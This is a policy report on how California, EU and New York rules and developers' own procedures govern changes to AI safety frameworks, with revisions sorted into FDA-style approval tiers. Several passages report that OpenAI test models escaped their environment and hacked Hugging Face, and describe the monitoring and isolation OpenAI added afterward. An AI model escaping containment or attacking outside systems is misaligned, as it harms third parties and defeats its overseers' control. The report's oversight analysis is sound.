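California requires a large AI developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version, with its reasons for the change, within 30 days. A developer that has signed the EU's code of practice must send the new version to the AI Office, an EU regulator, within five business days. A New York law much like California's takes effect on 1 January 2027. None of the three requires permission or advance notice, so all would fall in the FDA's tier for changes that companies report afterwards. The only checks before a change are those developers have set for themselves.

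### California's 30 days

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. Its rules on safety frameworks cover "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and review it at least once a year.

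If the company makes a "material modification" to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version, along with "a justification for that modification". It can act on the new version before publishing it. Under FDA's CBE-30, by contrast, a manufacturer must notify the agency at least 30 days before distributing the changed product.

Under the statute, the 30-day period starts only when the developer changes the framework itself. The National Law Review summarizes the rule as a duty to update the framework within 30 days of any material change, which readers could take to mean that a new danger starts the period.

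The California Legislature defined twelve terms for the law, including "deploy" and "property", but not "material modification". Correcting a spelling mistake isn't material, and deleting a promise to stop training a dangerous model surely is. The statute has no rule for harder cases, such as replacing one safety test with another or changing "will" to "may" in a sentence about outside testers. FDA's terms are vague too, but FDA has published decades of examples, and the California statute contains none. By 1 January 2027, and each year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update three of the law's definitions, all of which concern the models and companies the law covers.

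So the developer first judges whether a revision is material, much as the maker of a 510(k) device judges its own changes. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to record why it considered a revision immaterial, as a device maker does in a letter to file. The revised text should still appear on the developer's website, because it has to publish the framework it uses. But without a justification or a list of changes, outsiders would have to compare the two versions line by line to notice the revision.

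The statute doesn't specify how detailed a justification must be, so a developer might argue that one sentence about "evolving science" is enough. The developer can redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes what kind of material it removed and why, and keeps the full text for five years. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, which would cover a dishonest justification. There is an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

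SB 53 doesn't require the developer to send the new framework to any state agency. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents and summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, but it has no role in framework changes. Officials, like the public, have to check the developer's website to learn of a change.

### What happens if a developer doesn't comply

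A large developer that fails to publish a required document, or that breaks its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state Attorney General can sue. Since the rule applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the maximum penalty for a single violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, and the publicity would probably hurt a company more than the fine. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still legally unclear what counts as violating a framework, especially a vague one.

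SB 53 sets up no routine inspections like FDA's to help the Attorney General find violations, but it protects some employees who report them. The protection covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, who are the most likely to notice that the company has stopped following its published policy. From 2027 the Attorney General must publish an anonymized annual summary of their reports.

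Little public evidence exists so far on how well this works. In September 2026, Mission Local reported that state lawmakers thought it "unclear" whether AI companies were following state law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) described California in November as still deciding basic questions about how to implement SB 53, including how detailed the frameworks should be.

### The amendments OpenAI asked for

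*OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. In July, two models that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to disclose this. The law treats a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although some other kinds of harm or deception also count.

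OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, make developers monitor them for serious incidents, and set stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development. These requests would have closed the gap that the July incident exposed, but they wouldn't have affected the clause on framework changes, which gives developers 30 days to publish a revision and doesn't define "material".

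The Legislature doesn't appear to have acted on the request before its session ended on 31 August. On 7 December lawmakers introduced several new AI bills, which they will take up in a session that starts in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. One, AB 1, would build on SB 53. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses AB 1 but notes technical issues that lawmakers still need to fix. He expects a similar version to pass.

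### The European Union's five business days

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable general-purpose models. To show that it complies, a company can follow the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign when the code came out, so it has to show compliance in another way.

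The code's safety and security chapter treats framework changes more strictly than SB 53 in three ways. Signatories must include a changelog with every update, not only material ones, that gives a version number and date and describes how and why they changed the framework. They must also give an unredacted copy of the update to a regulator, the AI Office within the Commission. They must do this within five business days of confirming the update.

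The rule covers every update, so a developer can't avoid it by deciding that a change is minor. This is a heavier burden than FDA imposes on drug companies, which don't have to report editorial corrections. But a safety framework is one document of perhaps a few dozen pages, and adding a line to a changelog takes very little work.

Under the code, the public learns less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish a summary of the framework and its updates only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. SB 53 partly fills this gap for companies subject to both sets of rules, because it requires them to publish the framework itself.

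The code also requires a developer to assess its framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework, or the developer's adherence to it, has become materially inadequate. If the assessment shows that an update is needed, the developer must make it without undue delay.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. None of these powers lets it veto a framework update before the developer adopts it. They are closer to FDA's power to stop distribution after a CBE-0, except that FDA receives a CBE-0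 no later than the day the change takes effect.

### New York from January 2027

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025, and lawmakers then amended it to follow California's SB 53 closely. As amended, it has the same requirement to publish a materially modified framework and a justification within 30 days. A developer that complies with California's rule on framework changes will therefore have little more to do in New York. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

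Ziosi lists New York and Illinois among the states that SB 53 has inspired to adopt similar rules.

### One change under all three sets of rules

Suppose a developer has signed the EU code and is covered by both state laws. On Monday, 1 March 2027, it deletes a commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards before each release. On Friday, 5 March, it releases a new model without such a test.

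The developer must give the AI Office the new framework and its changelog by 8 March. The public may not see the new text and the reasons for the change until 31 March, 26 days after the model's release. If the AI Office receives the update on 8 March and objects that day, people will already have been using the model for three days.

The public might get an earlier clue from the transparency report that SB 53 requires a large developer to publish by the time it releases a new frontier model. The report must summarize the risk assessments, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps the company took to fulfill its framework. A careful reader on 5 March could notice that the report mentions no outside test of the safeguards, although the framework on the website still requires one.

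It is less clear whether the developer has broken the law. SB 53 requires the developer to comply with its framework but doesn't specify which version applies between a change and its publication. The developer could argue that it followed the version in force on 5 March. The Attorney General could reply that the only published version required a test, and that leaving that version on the website misled people about the company's compliance. FDA avoids this problem for major changes because the old description stays in force until the agency approves the new one.

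### What developers require of themselves

Some developers have promised to do more than these laws require before they revise a framework. The procedures below come from the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in 2025. Anthropic has since replaced its text, and Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, so some details may have changed.

Anthropic's procedure was the most demanding. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, proposed changes, and the board of directors had to approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. Anthropic also promised to publish each new version before it took effect and to record the differences in a changelog. For the public, that amounted to the notify-first tier. But the promise set no minimum period of notice, so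 publishing a new version an hour before applying it would have been enough.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed proposed changes to the framework and made a recommendation, but the company's leadership decided. Stelling and colleagues quote the framework's statement that "Leadership is responsible for all final decisions". The framework also allowed leadership to act without the group's participation. A board committee could reverse a decision. OpenAI published a summary of the main changes with its 2025 revision.

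Google DeepMind was the least specific. Its framework said that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" would review updates, but didn't name them. The previous version had named three internal councils with a role in governance, and the company replaced their names with a reference to an "appropriate governance function". An outsider therefore can't tell who has to agree to a change, or check whether they did.

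These are all forms of internal approval. The FDA requires internal approval too, but doesn't accept it as a substitute for outside review when a change could significantly affect safety. A board that approves a weaker commitment may be doing its job of protecting the company's interests.

SB 53 may give these promises some legal force. A framework must describe how the developer revisits and updates it, and the developer must comply with its own framework. On a plain reading, a company that promised to consult its board before a change and didn't could face a penalty. But the law doesn't require the company to make such a promise, and the company could remove it after consulting its board once more. Promising nothing might even be legally safer. FDA closes the equivalent loophole for device manufacturers by requiring a new submission for almost any change to a predetermined change control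 plan.

| Rule | Before or after the change? | Who learns of it | Can an outside authority block the change? | Nearest tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Up to 30 days after, if material | The public | No | Report later |
| EU code | Up to five business days after the developer confirms the update | The AI Office | No, but the Commission can act against the model later | Report later |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Up to 30 days after, if material | The public | No | Report later |
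| Anthropic's 2025 procedure | Before | The board and the Trust, then the public | No | Notify first |
| OpenAI's 2025 procedure | Before | The Safety Advisory Group and leadership | No | None (internal review) |
| Google DeepMind's 2025 procedure | Before | Unnamed governance bodies | No | None (internal review) |

Governments can sometimes stop a model even though they can't stop a change to its developer's safety policy. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, within days of its release, under an export-control directive that cited national security. The order applied only to that model and gave the department no say over what Anthropic's framework would require of the next one.

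### Have developers weakened their commitments?

Two studies have looked at this, and both found that some have. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, first published their study of twelve frameworks in December 2025 and later revised it. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, decides which are acceptable, and reduces them, as well as who is in charge. The researchers gave reasons and supporting quotations for each of the 780 scores so that others could check them.

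The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%, which means much of the shortfall is in commitments that at least one competitor had already made. The scores measure only what companies have written down, so they don't show whether a company follows its document or has careful internal procedures that the document leaves out.

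Vague risk limits also make changes harder to judge. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate in terms that outsiders could verify. If a framework promises to keep risk "acceptable", the company can accept twice as much risk without changing the text, and neither SB 53 nor the EU code would require it to announce a revision. A drug company can't loosen an impurity limit this way, because the limit is a number.

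The finding that some commitments weakened rests on only two companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, which revised their frameworks while the researchers were scoring them. Both made some commitments vaguer or more discretionary without a clear explanation. Two revisions are too few to show how often this happens. The researchers also accept that a company may simplify its public text while strengthening its internal process, or may have learned that an earlier commitment was badly designed. They contrast the two revisions with version 3 of Anthropic's policy, which removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally but came with extensive public reasoning. Publishing the reasons for a change doesn't make a weaker commitment stronger, but it lets critics dispute those reasons.

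The second study, the latest edition of the AI Safety Index, received more attention. Public radio carried WBUR's item about it, *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, publishes the index about twice a year. This edition compared nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public documents, news reports and test results up to 3 June 2026, and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. They could weigh the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

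| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The index reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached specified danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

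The grades depend heavily on who gives them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalizes companies that release their models openly, because their customers can add their own safety controls. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies say about their practices and that poor disclosure can look like poor safety.

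These objections matter less for the finding about pause pledges, because anyone can compare the old and new frameworks to see whether a pledge was removed. The reviewers' judgement that the changes undermined safety is more open to dispute, since a company might reasonably think that pausing alone would only let a less careful rival take the lead.

The index also suggests that legal deadlines have had some effect. As American and European compliance dates approached, five companies, including the four that weakened their pause pledges, published or updated fuller frameworks. Some of the new texts lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

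## Which revisions of an AI safety framework would fall into which tier?

Under FDA's criteria, a developer would need prior approval to drop a commitment to pause. It could add a safeguard as soon as it gave notice, and it could remove a completed goal and report this later. Many real revisions are harder to assign to a tier, because developers strengthen one clause and weaken another in the same release, or describe a narrower duty as a clarification.

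The sorting below is this report's own illustration. No law requires it, and it does not specify who would approve revisions or be notified of them.

### Four questions

FDA's rules for drugs and devices suggest four questions to ask about each changed clause:

1. Is the clause binding or explanatory? A clause is binding if it sets out what the developer will do, when it will act or who decides. The developer can rewrite its explanations without a filing, as a drug company can with supportive information under ICH Q12.
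2. Does the change strengthen or weaken the clause? A developer can strengthen a clause as soon as it gives notice, much as a drug company can add a warning.
3. How much could the change raise the chance of severe harm? If the clause becomes weaker, a substantial potential for harm calls for prior approval, a moderate one for 30 days' notice, and a minimal one for a later report.
4. Does the change follow a protocol agreed beforehand? If so, it moves to a lighter tier.

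The third question requires the most judgement, because AI policy has nothing like FDA's decades of published examples. As at FDA, a revision's tier depends on the effects that type of revision could have, not on the effects it turned out to have.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, makes the first question harder to answer because it introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose contents are "not hard commitments but rather public goals". These goals are more than explanations, because Anthropic promises to grade itself against them in public, but the company breaks no rule if it misses one. The sorting below therefore treats removing an unfinished goal as a moderate weakening at most.

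The fourth question rarely helps yet, because the laws now in force give developers no way to agree on a protocol with a regulator. The nearest equivalent is a goal that a developer publishes together with the test for meeting it.

### Nine revisions

| Revision | Before | After | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard leaves out "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | Leaves out all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | Prior approval | Relaxes a security limit |
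| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | No training or release of potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards | Firm duty to delay only in certain competitive situations | Prior approval | Removes a limit on training and release |
| Anthropic 3.2, April 2026 | Oversight trust has no stated power to request outside review | Trust can request it and must approve the reviewers | Notify first, no wait | Adds a check |
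| Anthropic 3.3, May 2026 | Threshold: AI significantly helps a team make weapons far worse than COVID-19 | Threshold: AI replaces scarce experts; weapons as bad as COVID-19 or worse | Prior approval | Partly raises a threshold |
| Anthropic roadmap, October 2026 | Goal of outperforming outside hackers at finding flaws | Removed as complete | Report later | Met a test set in advance |
| Anthropic roadmap, October 2026 | Goal of checking training data against Claude's Constitution | Retired; check no longer routine | Notify first, 30-day wait | Drops a check, but only a goal |
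| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release above "medium risk" | Release of "high risk" models possible with safeguards | Prior approval | Relaxes a limit on release |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Monitoring focused on the riskiest work | Monitoring for all tool-using reinforcement learning on its strongest models | Notify first, no wait | Adds a safeguard |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Names three internal councils | "Appropriate governance function" | Notify first, 30-day wait | Obscures who decides |

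Anthropic's version 2.2 changed only a footnote, and Anthropic (2026) calls the change minor in the version history on its website. Anthropic argued that the excluded insiders hardly affected the risk, because only a few employees could steal a model and criminals were more likely to get dangerous help through a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards. That may be right, but the footnote defined whom the security had to stop. FDA likewise cares more about which part of an endoscope a company changes than about how many millimeters it adds. A drug company normally needs approval to relax a limit, even if it has a good argument for the new one.

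Outsiders cannot easily tell which tier Google DeepMind's revision belongs in, because the new wording may not reflect a change in the company's internal process. Little has changed if the same three councils still do the same work, but the revision belongs in the top tier if one of them could block a release and has lost that power. A 30-day wait would give a regulator time to ask the company whether this happened.

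The two roadmap changes, both made on 19 October 2026, show why the reason for removing a goal matters. The completed goal concerned red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the company set out in February to build an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. It would judge success by a report on whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate".

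Anthropic then ran an automated system on the same eight questions it had given the outsiders, against three generations of its safeguards. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one or two days, while the outsiders had taken weeks or months. Anthropic removed the goal more than two months before its target date. It ran and judged the test itself, but it had published the test eight months earlier, so reporting the change afterwards seems enough. The policy still lists better internal red-teaming among Anthropic's plans for more capable models.

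The retired goal concerned Claude's Constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave. As part of that goal, Anthropic had planned to check a representative sample of its training data against the document. Anthropic explained in its roadmap updates that the check had found nothing that its existing reviews missed, so it no longer ran the check routinely. It also acknowledged that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than intended.

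A check that has found no problems may be redundant, or the problem it was meant to catch may not have occurred yet. A drug company can't drop an approved impurity test just because every batch has passed. If Anthropic had made the data check a binding commitment, dropping it would need prior approval. Since it was a goal, 30 days' notice is a reasonable compromise that would give outsiders time to ask for the results.

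### Version 3.0 and the commitment to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* centered on a promise that version 2.2 (2025) described as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to stop, whatever its competitors did.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the recommendations, but it still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained,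 and its own precautions fall short of theirs.

Some of Anthropic's duties don't depend on what its competitors do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic must keep at least its current protections against chemical and biological weapons, describe its models' capabilities and its monitoring where sabotage by AI is plausible, and pursue its roadmap goals once AI can automate research.

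Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. The danger depends on what every developer does, so if one pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace of development. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

In a post published with the new version, Anthropic (2026) added that the old promise had become hard to apply. It had expected to be able to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. But its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, and those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. This uncertainty weakened Anthropic's case for action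 by other companies and governments.

Anthropic also doubted that one company could meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require government help. Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining the future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought that would defeat the purpose. Instead, it changed the policy before reaching those levels and added the roadmap, a risk report every three to six months, and outside review of some of those reports.

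Critics doubt that the new policy would stop Anthropic from doing anything it wanted to do. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) expects the policy to influence the company somewhat. But he points out that it relies on flexibility and "strong argument", and that Anthropic can change it at any time, so "the central principle is trust". He thinks it mostly amounts to Anthropic doing what it believes is right. The old promise was valuable because it was supposed to hold even when the company would rather continue.

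The remaining duties to delay are also hard to trigger. The first duty applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence about its competitors' secret work, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information. That duty also ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Several companies release similar models within weeks of each other, so the duty might never apply.

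Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an early draft. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) quotes his comment to TIME that Anthropic "believes it needs to shift into triage mode" because methods of assessing and reducing risk are not keeping up with AI's capabilities. Anthropic's own diagnosis is similar, but it can also support keeping a promise to pause, since such a promise is most useful when safeguards have fallen behind.

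A revision can also affect other companies. Anthropic says that its first policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months. If companies copy each other's stronger commitments, they may copy the weaker ones too. By June 2026, according to the AI Safety Index, all three companies and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause.

A regulator could choose a tier without first deciding who is right. FDA requires prior approval for a new drug formula, even if the company is sure the formula is better, because a mistake could do substantial harm. Version 3.0 removed a limit on training and releasing dangerous models, so it belongs in the same tier. During the review, Anthropic would have had to argue that its rivals would not have paused too, and explain why a narrower exception wouldn't have been enough.

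Waiting would probably have done little harm. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals went ahead, had "not yet arisen". The old promise could have stayed in force for a few months while someone examined the new one. The case for moving quickly would have been stronger if Anthropic had been about to pause.

Anthropic did later pause, though no rule required it to. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This is some evidence against the fear that the company would stop only if a rule forced it to. But it doesn't change the revision's tier, which depends on what the revision allowed,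 and the managers who began a voluntary pause can end it whenever they choose.

### OpenAI's rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, the document it uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to develop and release. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that most of the framework dates from 2023, though the last full version appeared in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk". Under the 2025 version, it would consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar.

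The July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face prompted the new rewrite, as did evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached the framework's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that it had. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

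OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by early December, so only the parts it has described can be assigned to a tier. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or evaluation. OpenAI could write this requirement into the framework with immediate notice, because it adds a safeguard.

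Any change to the Critical threshold would need closer attention. OpenAI wants the framework to "better reflect the capabilities of future models", which could mean a higher threshold, a lower one or different categories. If OpenAI deleted the second condition, a model that could plan new attacks but could not find every type of flaw would no longer be Critical. This change would need prior approval, even if the new text were longer and stricter everywhere else.

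A full rewrite also makes a weakened clause easy to miss. Anthropic publishes a marked-up comparison with each of versions 3.1 to 3.4, but its version history lists none for 3.0, which the company calls a comprehensive rewrite. FDA warns device makers that rewriting a core algorithm may require a new submission even if they claim the same performance. A similar default would suit safety frameworks, so that a complete rewrite would need prior approval unless the developer supplied a table showing what happened to each old commitment.

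Even then, someone has to know which document to compare. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company complies with California and EU laws. Its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond those laws. If a regulator treated only the legal document as the baseline, OpenAI could drop one of those practices without triggering any tier. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance document.

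### When one release strengthens some clauses and weakens others

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, made five changes and corrected some typing errors.

| Change in version 3.4 | Direction | Tier if made alone |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold for automated AI research isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing | Narrows a trigger | Prior approval |
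| Full risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance | Weakens | Notify first, 30-day wait |
| Different outside reviewers may each read different sections | Could weaken | Notify first, 30-day wait |
| A report may describe the company as it was up to 30 days earlier | Weakens slightly | Report later |
| Anthropic must disclose that it has removed material from a public report | Strengthens | Notify first, no wait |
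| Typing errors corrected | Neither | No report |

Under FDA practice, a device maker can introduce minor changes at once while an independent change awaits review. Under the same rule, Anthropic could have started disclosing its redactions while it waited for approval of the new threshold. It could not have put the whole release in a light tier by arguing that the stronger clauses made up for the weaker ones.

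It is harder to tell which changes depend on each other. Anthropic must get an outside review if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge the risk. The policy relies partly on employees who have seen the full report to object if too much is left out. If fewer employees see the full report, fewer can object, so the change to staff access also affects the check on redactions. Under FDA's advice on related drug changes, Anthropic should file these two changes together under the stricter category and wait 30 days for both, although it could disclose redactions voluntarily in the meantime.

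Sometimes a change to one sentence makes a threshold harder to meet in one respect and easier in another. Before version 3.3, the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covered AI that could "significantly help" a team create weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Now the AI must be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, but the weapon need only be as damaging as COVID-19.

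Suppose a model greatly speeds up a team's work on an extremely deadly virus, but the team still needs a leading specialist. That model would probably have crossed the old threshold, but it would not cross the new one. Now suppose a second model can replace the specialist, but only for a virus about as harmful as COVID-19. It would cross the new threshold, but it would not have crossed the old one. Anthropic can't introduce the stricter half of the revision first, because the two halves define a single threshold. FDA's practice of classifying a change by its riskiest part suggests that the revision would need prior approval. That practice doesn't help a reviewer decide whether the new threshold is better overall, which depends on which of the two models is more likely to appear.

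### When a "clarification" narrows a duty

On 10 July 2026, Anthropic "clarified" when it would update the public version of Claude's Constitution. It had planned to do so within 90 days of relevant internal updates. Under the new wording, the 90 days start when Anthropic deploys, internally or externally, a model trained on the updated text.

Suppose Anthropic revises the document internally on 1 March and deploys a model trained on it on 1 July. Under the old wording, the public would see the revision by 30 May. Under the new wording, it might have to wait until 29 September. If Anthropic never deployed such a model, it would never have to publish the revision. The new wording is sensible in that a draft that no deployed model was trained on affects nobody. But it narrows the duty to publish, and outsiders lose the chance to comment before the model is in use.

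Under FDA's practice, a company doesn't have to report a corrected spelling mistake, but it can't avoid a filing by describing a real change as editorial. A change is real if the duty now requires something different. This duty was one of Anthropic's public goals, and the potential for severe harm seems limited, so 30 days' notice would be enough.

On 29 July, Anthropic corrected a deadline on its roadmap from 15 September to 30 September. An entry from 5 May had already given the later date, and the earlier one was a typing error. FDA treats a software repair in the same way if it only returns a device to its cleared specification. The 5 May entry, by contrast, delayed a goal by moving its deadline from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on other security improvements.

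FDA's test is less useful when the original text was ambiguous. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the threshold for automated AI research covered a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean either twice as much progress in AI or twice as much output from each researcher. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1. A model would probably have met the second definition sooner, because progress also depends on things like computing power, so doubling researchers' output doesn't necessarily double it.

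Anthropic announced that the edit did not significantly change the policy's substance. The policy's changelog describes the revision as mostly clarifying, but with "some substantive changes" to this threshold. The definition matters because it determines when Anthropic's duties to delay can apply and when a heavily redacted report needs outside review.

Version 3.4 also ruled out measuring the doubling against the rate of progress expected without AI tools. Suppose AI used to improve ninefold a year. Doubling that rate would mean 81-fold improvement a year (9 × 9), or two years' progress in one. Suppose instead that progress would have slowed to threefold a year, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. The tools have doubled the rate compared with what would otherwise have happened (3 × 3 = 9), but AI is improving no faster than before, so the threshold is not met. Anthropic wanted to detect the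 point at which AI begins to speed up its own improvement dramatically, and it reasoned that a trend like this might simply continue.

FDA has no rule for choosing between two honest readings of an old text. A cautious regulator could assume the stricter reading unless the developer had earlier evidence of what it meant, as Anthropic did for the date. For the series of edits, a regulator following FDA's practice for devices would compare the threshold in version 3.4 with the one in 3.0, so two modest clarifications could add up to a change that needs approval.

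### When a new test moves an old threshold

A developer can also change when a threshold applies without changing its wording. Suppose a framework requires stronger safeguards for a model that "significantly helps" a novice build a weapon. Whether a model meets that threshold depends on how the developer measures help. If a model scores above the threshold on the old test but below it on a new one, the developer can release it with weaker safeguards, and comparing the two versions of the framework would show no difference.

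A similar issue arose under Anthropic's first policy, which named placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could act autonomously. Anthropic used different tasks, which it believed gave a stronger assessment, but later acknowledged that the policy might have required a revision first. In version 2.0, Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance and instead required a case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It considered board approval of each test impractical because its best tests changed so often.

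FDA would include the test in the binding text. In the ICH mixing example, the company that relies on an online analyzer needs prior approval to change how it measures. A device maker probably needs a new 510(k) if its design passes only under a new test or a different pass mark. But a drug company can switch to a laboratory method that is at least as good and mention it in the annual report. An AI developer could similarly run the old and new tests on the same models. It could report the switch later if the new test flagged every model that the old one did, but would need approval if a model passed only because of the new test.

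This comparison fails when the old test no longer works. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in its training data, so it built a version with 20 more recent flaws. A chemist can usually learn something from running both methods on the same sample, but an AI test that every new model passes can't show whether its replacement is stricter. For biological weapons, Anthropic found that even a long laboratory trial could be inconclusive. FDA's rules depend on an established way to check a new measurement, which may not yet exist for the most dangerous AI capabilities.

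### When a developer has to act at once

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its advanced models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then restored a more limited way of running code, isolated risky work from its networks and extended its monitoring. The monitoring system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they should pause the activity. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

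FDA's drug and device rules treat an urgent safeguard differently. A drug company can add a quality test at once, but the maker of the heart monitor has to wait for clearance to add its loose-electrode alarm, which could do harm if it worked badly. OpenAI's monitoring could also do some harm by interrupting legitimate work, including defending computers against attack.

The drug rule still seems the better model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the escaped model had not been monitored because OpenAI had underestimated it. If OpenAI had needed approval before adding monitoring, the gap would have stayed open after everyone knew about it, whereas a regulator could still correct a poorly designed safeguard later.

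Lifting an emergency measure is more difficult. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large training run that it had held back until new safety requirements were in place. The pause had never been part of its framework, so OpenAI could end it without a revision. If a developer added an emergency stop to its framework, FDA's rule on contraindications would allow the addition immediately but require clearance to remove it. Companies might then hesitate to stop at all. A developer could avoid this by stating at the outset which tests would end the stop. If a regulator agreed to those tests, lifting the stop would follow a protocol and need only a later report.

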